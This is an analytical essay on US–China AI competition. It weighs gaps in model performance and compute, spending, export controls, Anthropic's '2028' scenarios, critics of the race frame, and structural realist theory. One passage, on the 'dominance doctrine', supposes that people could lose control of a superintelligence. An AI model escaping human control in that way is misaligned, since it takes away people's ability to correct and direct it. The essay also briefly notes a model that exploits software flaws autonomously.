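# The case that US–China AI competition is a real and consequential race

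## The competition and the dispute about it

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence (AI). Stanford University's AI institute, Stanford HAI (2026), counted 50 notable new models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. American and Chinese companies compete for customers and engineers, both governments restrict the trade in AI chips, and both militaries want to use the technology. American officials of both parties call this a race, but many scholars and commentators object to the word. Some think it is inaccurate, and some think it suits people who want more power plants and fewer rules. The opposing argument is that the rivalry is real whatever it is called, that its outcome will affect military power and political order, and that if one country drops out, the other won't follow.

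### Who is competing

Private companies build the American models. The leading laboratories are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Much of their computing runs in the data centres of a few very large firms, the "hyperscalers": Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Nvidia designs most of the chips. The Department of Commerce is the part of the federal government that matters most to the competition, because it decides which chips American firms may sell to China.

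China's best-known developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba (whose models are called Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai, also called Zhipu (GLM), and ByteDance (Doubao). Huawei makes the leading Chinese AI chip, the Ascend. Most of these are commercial firms too, but they work under a government that includes AI in its five-year plans. The Chinese Communist Party (CCP) directs that government and commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the country's armed forces. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told a committee of the House of Representatives in April 2026 that China's military and security agencies had long sought to use AI for defence and attack.

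### What they are competing over

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability yet reached. Building one takes a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train and run models, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Analysts often measure compute in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 design) that would do the same work.

Compute is also where Washington has tried hardest to hold China back. US and allied export controls restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The restrictions on machines may hinder China more than those on chips. The think tank IFP blames them for Huawei's inability to produce AI chips at scale. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* recounts that the United States relaxed its controls on one strong Nvidia chip, the H200, and Beijing then limited imports to protect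 its own chip industry. *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) covers a November 2026 Commerce Department rule that tightened controls again by restricting China's access over the internet to advanced chips in other countries. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes Washington as still undecided between making deals with Beijing and enforcing the controls strictly.

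Developers in the two countries also tend to release their models differently. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers produced by training, so anyone can download, run and modify it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access. R. David Edelman, a former White House official now at Brookings and MIT, compares a closed model to a restaurant and an open one to getting the recipe. The comparison slightly overstates what developers of open models release. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full account of training data required by the standard definition of open-source AI. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, likewise reserves "open source" for models whose developers also release data and code. His examples of open-weight models are Meta's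 Llama and four Chinese families: Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM. Most of the top Chinese models are open-weight and most of the top American ones are closed, so many estimates of the gap between the countries are really estimates of the gap between open and closed models.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Superintelligence would be AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Neither has an agreed test. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), Edelman said that nobody will get "some big memo" when AGI arrives, and that one could argue a form of it already exists.

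### The gap between the models

Analysts usually measure the American lead in months, counting the time since an American model first matched the best Chinese model's score on some set of tests. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) did this for 3 December 2026 with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts older and newer models on one scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model from any country, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, a lead of about three months. Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 368.

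The size of the gap depends on when it is measured. When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, the gap to the closed frontier was 64 days. It has grown by a day every day since and will keep growing until a better open model appears. Earlier Chinese releases were further behind at launch. DeepSeek-R1 trailed by 130 days in January 2025, and Kimi K3 by 95 days in July 2026. China leads among open-weight models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, so it trailed Kimi by about three months.

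Raschka's estimate of a 93-day gap could be too high or too low. The comparison would miss a Chinese company's best model if the company kept it closed, and the real gap would then be smaller. Laboratories may also have reached these scores privately before releasing their models. If American laboratories hold back stronger models for longer than Chinese ones do, the real gap is larger.

Other measures mostly give longer gaps. *Open-weight models*, a collection from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. That figure comes from the group's own index, which combines many tests into one score. The average gap on the index was 8 points, which Epoch AI likens to the step from OpenAI's GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Mozilla found a lag of 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks, in human working hours, that open and closed models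 can complete.

In cybersecurity the Chinese models are further behind. On 16 October 2026 Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its index of hacking and defensive skills, matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The British and American governments have tested slightly older models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were level with closed models released four to seven months before them. It put the gap at six to ten months through most of 2025. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity at its release, but still well short of the strongest closed American models.

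Part of the spread may come from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks, the standard tests used to score models. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine with public questions and eight to ten months behind on the eight with private questions. Developers can tune a model to public questions, on purpose or by accident, so the private benchmarks are probably a better guide to general ability. That would support the longer estimates, such as the six to nine months that Dan Wang of Stanford's Hoover Institution gave in November 2026 in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. For publicly released models, a reasonable estimate of the gap is three to four months on broad indexes and six to seven months in cybersecurity, though there is some reason to suspect that the broad indexes overstate the Chinese models' ability.

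### Compute

The American advantage in compute is much larger, and it is growing. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes for itself. The estimate is possible because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the last stage of manufacture, and customs records give a good idea of where they go next. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), which reports on the same data, adds that the American share of new compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's chips, but its share of computing power is lower because Chinese buyers depend on weaker chips.

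The same imbalance appears at individual sites. Liang (2026) found in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three* that three of the 60 largest AI data centres in operation or under construction are Chinese. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. It also expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

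Writers who turn these shares into a ratio get slightly different answers. Wang says the United States has roughly seven times China's compute, based on the ratio of 72 to 10. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, says nine times. Neither ratio measures how much compute a Chinese laboratory can use. Customs data show which country a chip ended up in, but a Chinese company can rent chips in another country, a practice the November rule is meant to restrict. On the American side, Epoch AI thinks that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading laboratories.

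AI compute can also be counted by owner instead of by location. Five American firms, the four hyperscalers and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The ownership data exclude chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI thinks the number smuggled could be significant but is unlikely to reach the millions China would need to close much of the gap.

### Money

Spending comparisons are rougher, because the available totals measure different things. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have together announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings. This is capital spending, mostly on data centres and chips. Alibaba, one of the biggest Chinese spenders, plans to spend a little over $53 billion over three years, and Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025, as Chan told Congress. For Chinese cloud companies as a group, DC Journal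 cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of $70 billion. All of these figures except Microsoft's 2025 spending are plans or forecasts and could change.

The gap in private investment is even wider. Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, put 2025 investment at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1, according to *US vs China*, an unofficial website. The ratio surely overstates the difference in total effort, because it excludes state money, and the Chinese state subsidises both AI developers and the electricity for their data centres. Revenue may be a better sign of what each side can sustain. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

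The Next Web (2026) noted in April that the United States led China by less than three percentage points in model performance, despite having 23 times the private investment. This is partly because Chinese engineers have become very good at getting results from limited hardware. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, may also contribute, though Brookings considers it only a partial cause. A third possibility is that compute matters less for matching a frontier model than for running millions of copies of it, in which case the American advantage would appear in use before it appeared in test scores.

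### The dispute

The race frame means describing US–China AI competition as a race that one side must win, and judging policies by whether they help to win it. Both parties in Washington use it. In 2021 a commission set up by Congress and led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the former deputy defence secretary Robert Work called China "an AI peer in many areas" and urged the United States to win the wider technology competition. Wilson Center's *Ten Steps to Win the AI Race* quotes the passage. The Biden administration introduced sweeping chip controls in 2022, and CISAC's *America Is Winning the Race for Global AI Primacy—for Now* later advised Donald Trump to build on Biden's work if he wanted to stay ahead. Trump's officials share that aim. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum has said that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race", and Treasury Secretary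 Scott Bessent has said that it must keep its lead over a China that is "trailing substantially".

Chan and Edelman are among the critics. Asked in the Brookings podcast whether "race" was the right word, Chan said no, because it "flattens everything". Edelman said that in the United States the idea of a race was closer to a justification for policies already chosen, though he thought it had deeper roots in China's politics and economy.

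Defenders of the race frame find this sort of answer naive, because they think Beijing will press on whatever Americans call the contest. Schmidt and Burgum state the frame in its plainest form, as does *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a paper from the advisory firm American Global Strategies that makes national power depend on winning. Others are more measured. Wang wants Americans to pull ahead and thinks their own fears about AI are partly what stops them, while Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, argue that democracies have a narrow window in which to build a lasting advantage in data centres and chips. The dispute is mostly about what the two countries are trying to reach and how much it would matter if China got there first. Very little of it is about the figures. Chan told Congress that China's top models were several months or more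 behind and that its laboratories were short of compute, and Wang would agree on both points.

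## What is claimed when the competition is called a race

Someone who calls the competition a race may be making any of four claims: that the United States and China seek advantage over each other, that they seek the same thing, that it matters greatly who is ahead, and that each should therefore go faster. A critic who refutes one of these can seem to have refuted them all, so it helps to test each claim separately against a case that is hard for it.

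### Four claims in one word

The claim that the two states seek advantage over each other is the easiest of the four to defend, because it requires only that each government wants to be stronger than the other and acts on that wish. The defence think tank NIPP (2026) argues that the two countries want different world orders and that AI is a means of getting the power to shape one. Cooperation is the hard case for this claim, but rivals can cooperate, as Washington and Moscow did by maintaining a hotline for most of the Cold War. Around Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) noted that Trump and Xi were due to talk about AI again in Shenzhen in November.

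The claim that the United States and China seek the same thing fails if the United States wants the most capable models while China wants cheap models in every factory and robot. Each could then get what it wanted. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, lists a dozen things a country can lead in, including cyber defence, robotics and manufacturing, and points out that different countries could lead in different ones. The two would still be rivals, though, because each could use its lead against the other, for example if one had better hacking tools and the other had more drone factories.

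The atomic bomb is the hard case for the claim that it matters who is ahead, and Sam Roggeveen discusses it in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* The Second World War would surely have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first. In the Cold War, coming second or third seems to have mattered much less. So the importance of a lead depends on what the countries are doing to each other while it lasts, as well as on the weapon. Bessent's version of the claim does not allow for this. If China "were to pull away from us on AI", he said in September, according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026), "nothing else would matter". But he was describing a widening gap, which is a stronger condition than a lead of a few months.

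The position of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is hard to reconcile with the claim that each side should go faster. He agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, yet his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) recalls that in January he had thought slowing down basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on. He now thinks democracies can slow down, but only by as much as their lead. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reported that Trump, considering the same rivalry, refused any slowdown. The rivalry alone therefore does not settle how fast to go, since people who agree about China can disagree about speed.

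### The premises and the two conclusions

Without the metaphor, the case that the competition is real and consequential has six premises:

1. The rivalry exists, whatever people call it.
2. The Chinese state aims to lead in AI and acts on that aim.
3. China's civilian AI reaches its military and security organs.
4. A lead in AI would shift military power.
5. A lead in AI would shape how people are governed.
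6. A country that holds back alone hands the advantage to its rival.

The case doesn't require the two countries to want the same thing, and it doesn't depend equally on all six premises. Military power (premise 4) and government (premise 5) are separate reasons to care who leads, and either would be enough. Premise 3 explains why a Chinese lead in AI is more worrying than, say, China's lead in solar panels. Premise 6 gives the worry a policy conclusion, and people in both countries reason this way. Leavy (2026) gives the American version in his title, *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, quotes a DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, who expects AI to take over his speciality within a year and keeps working on it anyway. Liu wrote that if he slacked off, "other companies' models would develop all the same".

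People draw two different conclusions from this. One is that the United States should compete seriously by continuing to build, guarding its advantage in chips, and preparing its armed forces and economy for a long contest. The other is that it should hurry to reach AGI before China, even if that means taking more risk. If the six premises are true, they support the first conclusion, but they are not enough on their own to support the second.

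*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes most of the assumptions behind calling the competition a race, under the name "dominance doctrine". On this view, once AI systems do most AI research, whoever is ahead improves faster and the gap grows by itself. The leader can then gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a position strong enough to neutralise every opponent's defences easily. The doctrine also holds that the leader can keep the AI under control. Without this last belief, the argument becomes a case against haste. Those who expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence mostly accept the rest of the doctrine, but conclude that building it first would be a disaster for the winner too.

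According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Biden administration officials took up these ideas after the release of ChatGPT and combined them with the existing rivalry with China. Their strategy became to keep China from reaching AGI first by restricting its access to chips.

If the competition is a race, hurrying must also help a country win. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) takes the rivalry as given and asks whether dropping safety rules would do so. It would help only if extra speed produced a lasting lead, the rules slowed developers substantially, and the gain in security exceeded the harm from less safe systems. Abiri rejects all three assumptions. The strongest evidence, which counts against a lasting lead, is that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months.

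The two conclusions also need different versions of premise 6. The conclusion that a country should compete needs only the premise that it would fall behind if it stopped. The conclusion that it should hurry needs the stronger premise that any slowing would be dangerous, which is hard to believe if the country has a comfortable lead.

### Anthropic's two scenarios

The fullest recent statement of the case is Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published on 14 May 2026. The company expects "transformative" AI by 2028 and describes two ways the world might look by then.

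In the first scenario, Washington has tightened its export controls and disrupted Chinese distillation of American models. The best American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing, so China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for the abilities that American laboratories release in 2028. In the second, Washington has left the loopholes open. Chinese models trail by only a few months, and China can still come out ahead because it puts them to work faster in its economy and armed forces, and because data centres built by Huawei and Alibaba spread through poorer countries.

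Anthropic sees the competition as having four fronts: intelligence (who builds the most capable models), domestic adoption, global distribution, and resilience (who stays politically stable through the economic upheaval). It ranks intelligence first but thinks a country that is behind there could make up for it by doing better at adoption and distribution.

Anthropic argues for each of the premises about China. Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. The PLA already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek's models. A government that controls a new military capability could field it in "weeks, not years". Dictators have always needed people to watch and punish others for them, and AI may remove that limit. Anthropic also argues that in a close race, companies would skip safety precautions and governments would hesitate to require them, while a long lead would make it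 easier to be cautious. It adds that Chinese laboratories are less careful, noting that only three of the top 13 had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025.

Anthropic's paper rejects part of the race frame, because the word "race" can give "the false impression that there is a finish line" when the competition is an ongoing contest for advantage. But it also calls 2026 a likely "breakaway opportunity" and wants to "lock in" the American lead before the window closes. These statements are connected by a belief that being ahead helps a country get further ahead. More compute allows more experiments, which produce better methods, and models increasingly help to build their successors. This is a milder form of the first belief in the dominance doctrine. If it is correct, there could well be a point after which the country behind can't catch up, which for policy is not very different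 from a finish line.

Even so, Anthropic's proposals are closer to competing seriously than to hurrying. It wants the government to close the gaps in chip controls, deter distillation and promote American AI abroad. It does not ask for weaker safety rules. Most of the longer lead it wants would come from slowing China down. That lead would have to be much longer than the current one, since even 12 months is at least three times the current gap on broad indexes.

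Anthropic also has a commercial stake in the answer. Two of its three requests would hold back its competitors, and the third would help it sell Claude. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) observed in September that the company was winning the commercial AI race and preparing to sell shares, with talk of a $30 trillion market. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, attributes the company's position to anxiety, though that newspaper is hardly neutral either. None of this makes Anthropic's argument wrong, and its compute figures roughly match Epoch AI's. The claim that deserves the most suspicion is that Chinese laboratories keep up largely through distillation and evasion of the chip controls. The whole case for a 12 to 24 month lead depends on that claim, and Brookings regards distillation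 as only a partial cause.

### What the critics attack and what they grant

In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official now at Stanford, disputes the Trump administration's picture of a race with one finish line and one winner. He thinks the most likely outcome is an "asymmetric" bipolarity, with American firms ahead in the most advanced services and Chinese firms ahead in spreading cheaper technology and building AI into machines. An advantage in one area does not automatically carry over to another.

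This is an objection to the claim that the two countries seek the same thing. It barely affects the six premises, though it casts some doubt on premise 4, since a lead in models need not become a lead in weapons. Kahl still expects a long competition, and he worries that selling China high-end chips will help its companies gain ground. In an earlier essay, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre counted at least five separate races with China, including innovation, adoption in the economy and influence over the world's AI suppliers. Their list overlaps heavily with Anthropic's four fronts. Kahl and Anthropic therefore describe much the same contest, although he rejects the race frame and Anthropic half accepts it.

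Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, objects to Anthropic's claims about the competition as well as to the word "race". In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* he accuses the company of religious dogmatism, meaning that it firmly believes things it has not shown and has no interest in contrary evidence. His main complaint is about timing. In January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and the expected date is now 2028. Ding's research on more than ten earlier technologies found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics. If AI follows that pattern, a lead of a year or two will have little effect on the military balance (4), and the drawbacks of export controls, such as pushing China to make its own chips, will matter more.

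Ding also denies that China is better than the United States at moving civilian technology into its military, which weakens premise 3. On premise 5, he says it is "a big leap" from China keeping pace in AI to entrenched repression around the world, though he grants that AI surveillance is a real concern. He also sees "some validity" in Anthropic's warning that the CCP would have had first access to a Chinese equivalent of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software flaws by itself.

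That concession matters more than Ding allows. Electrifying an army means rebuilding most of it, but a hacking unit needs only the model and people who can use it. Firefox's developers, with access to Mythos, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Ding's history is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform whole armies in weeks, but it is a weaker guide to cyber operations, which AI can affect before it has spread far.

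The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) make the broadest attack on the idea of a race in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. Like Anthropic, they say there is no finish line, but they also argue that a lead is worth little because knowledge leaks. When OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024, it said little about how the model worked. But the release showed competitors that the approach was viable, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. So a country that speeds up may speed up its rival too. They argue that the only permanent victory would come from conquering the other side or threatening it with annihilation.

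This objection targets premise 4 and the conclusion that America should hurry. It mostly leaves intact the case for competing seriously. Arbel and Tokson say that an American lead is "worth having" and that a durable one might come from chip design, lithography, data centres and power. They concede that leads in the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, because factories and tacit skill are hard to copy. Anthropic would agree, and would add that governments can prevent some leaks to rivals, for example by acting against distillation. However, no law can stop a rival from learning that something is possible.

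The professors also doubted that self-improving AI would give anyone a runaway lead. Later evidence counts against their view of the pace of progress. By September, Amodei was reporting that AI had advanced drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. Their doubt about a runaway lead looks better supported so far, since the gap at release shrank by Raschka's measure between Moonshot's July and November models, though counting unreleased American models could change that result.

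Arbel and Tokson's remaining objection is that the race frame may create the rivalry it describes. Each country's investment looks hostile to the other, which invests more in response, and both end up less safe. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, and Arbel and Tokson say that the metaphor in effect "manufactures" one. In the usual account, though, states fall into a security dilemma because they can't be sure of each other's intentions, and metaphor plays no part. If that is what is happening here, the rivalry would continue even if Washington stopped calling it a race.

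## Rivalry produced by the structure of international politics

The idea that uncertainty can keep two states at odds, whatever they say in public, comes from structural realism. Structural realists hold that states compete because no authority stands above them, and that ideology and rhetoric do little to change this. If they are right, the first premise of the case is true almost by default, because the United States and China are the two strongest states and would be rivals whatever the character of the CCP. But a theory that requires so little evidence may not explain much.

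### From anarchy to rivalry

Kenneth Waltz set out the theory in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). John Mearsheimer, who later built a harsher version of it, reduces Waltz's argument to two assumptions in *Reckless States and Realism*: states are the key actors and live in anarchy, and they want above all to survive. Anarchy here means only that states have no authority above them. Waltz deduces that states will care a great deal about the balance of power and will try to be somewhat stronger than their potential rivals, because this improves their chances of survival.

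The political scientist Randall Schweller pointed out that if every state wants only to survive, it isn't obvious why any of them should feel threatened. Mearsheimer's answer is to add uncertainty about intentions, since some state may be an aggressor, or may become one, and the others can't tell which. *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), his main statement of the theory, also assumes that great powers have some ability to attack each other and that they act rationally.

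A state under attack has no police to call, so it must be able to protect itself. How much strength it needs depends on how much other states have. It can't verify their intentions, which could change under a new leader, so it watches what they can do. Washington therefore has to consider what a future Chinese leader could do with superior forces, and Beijing has to consider the same about a future American president.

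This argument does not depend on what kind of government either country has. *The Relevance of Realism*, in The Wilson Quarterly, recounts Waltz's view that the spread of democracy left international politics as anarchic as before, and that no state could be sure of keeping its current friends. On this view, a democratic China with the same economy would still worry Washington. Mearsheimer reached a similar conclusion about China in 2001, eleven years before Xi Jinping took power. He predicted that a rich China would try to dominate Asia because dominance is the safest position a state can have, and that the United States would try to prevent it.

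Waltz holds that states want a modest margin of power, while Mearsheimer holds that they want as much as they can get at acceptable risk. Critics have mostly focused on Mearsheimer. Snyder (2002), in *Mearsheimer's World*, called Mearsheimer's book a major advance but thought its pessimism not fully justified, partly because it neglected institutions and domestic politics. Slenzok (2025), in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?*, argues that three of Mearsheimer's five assumptions (uncertainty, the primacy of survival and rationality) are either untenable or too weak to support his conclusions. These criticisms weaken Mearsheimer's account of how far states will go more than they weaken the claim that a rivalry exists, which requires only that two governments worry about each other's strength and act on that worry.

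### Why AI would count as power

Waltz counts a state's population, territory, resources and economy as part of its power, along with its armed forces. Mearsheimer similarly treats wealth and population as "latent" power, the raw material of armies. Both theories cover AI without having to mention it, because a general-purpose technology, one that finds uses across the whole economy as electricity did, could add to both the economy and the armed forces.

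The National Interest's *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?*, an essay from Trump's first term, applies the realist view to AI. It compares AI's likely effect on commerce and security with that of semiconductors, computers and the web, and places AI within a "Thucydidean rivalry". The phrase refers to the Greek historian Thucydides, who thought the rise of Athens and the fear this caused in Sparta had made war between them inevitable.

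The essay adds that uncertainty about the technology is itself a reason to want the lead, because the leader finds out first which existing weapons are obsolete. Germany led in developing submarines before the First World War. British admirals learned how deadly they were in 1914, when a single U-boat sank three armoured cruisers in one morning, but Britain had already spent its money on a battle fleet. The example is only partly encouraging for countries in the lead, since Britain adapted and Germany lost the war.

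Much of the essay is about how AI strengthens one-party rule, but the structural realist argument doesn't depend on that. AI does worsen the problem realists describe in one respect, because analysts can count missiles in satellite photographs, but a data centre that trains a chatbot looks much like one that trains a hacking tool.

### Relative gains

Rivals still trade with each other, and most trades leave both better off. Waltz's explanation for why states nonetheless turn some of them down is that an insecure state has to ask "Who will gain more?" If the other side gets two thirds of the benefit, it may use the difference to do harm later. What a state gains compared with its rival is its relative gain. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), the political scientist Joseph Grieco turned the idea into a formula. If a deal brings a state a gain of V and its rival a gain of W,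 the deal's value to the state is

U = V − k(W − V)

where k is the state's sensitivity to the gap. Suppose V is 5 and W is 8. If k is 1, U is 5 − 3 = 2, and the state accepts. If k is 2, U is 5 − 6 = −1, and it refuses a deal that would have benefited both sides. The decision changes at k = 5/3. More generally, a state accepts as long as its rival gains less than (1 + 1/k) times as much as it does. At k = 1 it will tolerate a rival gaining almost twice as much, and at k = 2 only one and a half times as much.

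Grieco expected k to be larger between adversaries than between allies, but always above zero. He likened it to the "defence coefficient" in Lewis Richardson's mathematical model of arms races, which measures how strongly one state's fear makes it match another's weapons. He also called states "defensive positionalists", meaning they mainly fear falling behind. The formula doesn't quite fit that description, because in it a state also benefits from getting ahead.

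A side-payment can reverse a refusal. With k at 2, if the rival handed over 0.2 of its gain, the split would be 5.2 and 7.8 and U would be zero. Any larger payment would make the deal acceptable. Grieco's examples of such payments include Sweden's offer to put up most of the money for a Nordic development bank so that Norway would join a common market. Relative gains therefore obstruct deals mainly when the parties can't shift the benefit from one to the other. This is a real problem with AI chips, because China can pay more for them, but no price gives Washington back the military use of a chip it has sold.

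A more serious defect of the formula, which Lieshout (1992) pointed out in *Neo-institutional realism*, is that it ignores what happens without the deal. A state facing destruction will join an alliance even if its partner gains far more, because the alternative is worse. The same reasoning applies to chip sales. Suppose that if Washington refused to sell, China would build up its own industry and gain 4 anyway, while the United States gained nothing. At k = 2, refusing is then worth 0 − 2 × 4 = −8, which is much worse than the −1 from selling. Opponents of export controls in effect make this argument when they warn that controls push China to make its own chips. The argument's strength depends on how many American chips China can replace, which is probably not many for now, because Huawei's output is still so small next to Nvidia's.

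Lieshout also showed that a state following the formula can accept an arrangement from which its partner gains more, although Grieco had written that states turn such arrangements down. If a state expects 25 units for itself and 60 for its partner, and k is 0.7, then U is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so the state accepts.

How much relative gains matter also depends on how many states are involved. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that they obstruct cooperation between two states but matter much less once there are more than two. Suppose the earlier example also included a third state of equal importance that gets nothing from the deal, and the first state compared itself with the average of the other two, which is 4. At k = 2, U is 5 − 2(4 − 5) = 7. The deal the first state refused is now attractive, because it gains more relative to the third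 state than it loses relative to the second.

Snidal thought this result damaged the realist argument, since most of world politics involves many states. Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions had let him avoid the realist case. Snidal replied in Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, with a further proof that the result did not depend on the assumptions Grieco disputed. But he allowed that relative gains may shape cooperation when a few states are central. Frontier AI is close to his two-state case because no third country comes near the United States and China in compute or notable models. Chip supply involves more countries, including Taiwan and the Netherlands, which is one reason Washington has needed its allies' help to enforce the controls.

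### The rivalry under four administrations

If the two countries' positions in the international system cause the competition, it should continue under presidents who talk about China differently. Barack Obama often said he welcomed the rise of a peaceful and prosperous China, but in 2015 his Commerce Department stopped Intel from supplying chips to upgrade Tianhe-2, a Chinese supercomputer that was then the world's fastest. Donald Trump talked mostly about trade deficits. His first administration put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019 and pressed the Dutch government to keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China.

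Joe Biden spoke of a contest between democracy and autocracy, kept most of Trump's restrictions and added the much broader chip controls of 2022. Shortly before those controls came out, his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, clearly expressed a concern for relative gains. He said that staying a couple of generations ahead in such technologies was no longer enough, and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible". Trump returned to office more interested in making deals and relaxed the controls on the H200, but his Commerce Department later tightened the rules on renting chips abroad.

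The competition's persistence is good evidence against the idea that any one administration created it through rhetoric. It is weaker evidence for structural realism, because Xi has led China for nearly all of this period. The competition may have lasted because the two states' positions in the international system stayed the same, or because Beijing kept acting the same way. American officials and chip companies also had their own reasons to keep particular policies in place.

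Japan is a better case for separating the effects of structure from those of the kind of government. In the 1980s it was a democracy and an American ally, and it was overtaking the United States in memory chips. Washington pressed it into an agreement on semiconductor trade in 1986, and the next year put 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese electronics. The United States will evidently fight even a democratic ally over chips, but it never tried to keep Japan from having advanced ones. Grieco's theory allows for this, since k should be lower for an ally. The contrast with China also means that much of the severity of the present controls comes from something other than China's technological strength.

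### Restraint, enmity and diffusion

Some realists think the same structure often favours restraint. In a security dilemma, each state's precautions alarm the other and leave both less safe. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the dilemma is mild when defence is easier than attack and when states can tell each other's defensive preparations from offensive ones.

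Charles Glaser argued in *Realists as Optimists* (1994) that a state that cares only about its own security will sometimes do better by holding back or agreeing to limits, because an arms race may provoke its rival or end in defeat. He applied this argument to China in 2011 and was fairly hopeful, because the Pacific Ocean and nuclear weapons allow the United States and China to be secure at the same time.

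AI does badly on Jervis's second test because the same model can find a software flaw for the owner to fix or for an attacker to exploit, and other states can't easily see which use a government intends. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a blog post by a political scientist, also objects that Glaser never explains how self-help leads to cooperation or what institutions would carry it out. Yet Glaser's point about nuclear weapons holds unless AI can defeat them. He gives good reason to doubt that rivals must always race, but his argument starts with two states that have cause to worry about each other, so it doesn't show that they aren't rivals.

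Alexander Wendt disputed the theory's premise. In *Anarchy is what states make of it* (1992), he argued that states learn to see each other as friends or enemies from how they treat each other, and that anarchy, the absence of a higher authority, does not by itself make them enemies. Canada and Cuba are both weak neighbours of the United States, but American power means something different to each. The history of US–China relations seems to support him. The two countries worked together against the Soviet Union from the 1970s and then became major trading partners, though anarchy had not changed.

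Realists reply that the two countries' relative power had changed. In the 1970s they had a common enemy, and China's economy grew from about an eighth the size of America's in 2000 to about three quarters by 2021, at market exchange rates. This explains the timing of the rivalry fairly well, but not why Washington fears China's AI models and not Britain's nuclear missiles. Wendt is probably right that the two countries partly created their enmity, but that doesn't mean they can easily end it, because each would have to trust that the other had really changed.

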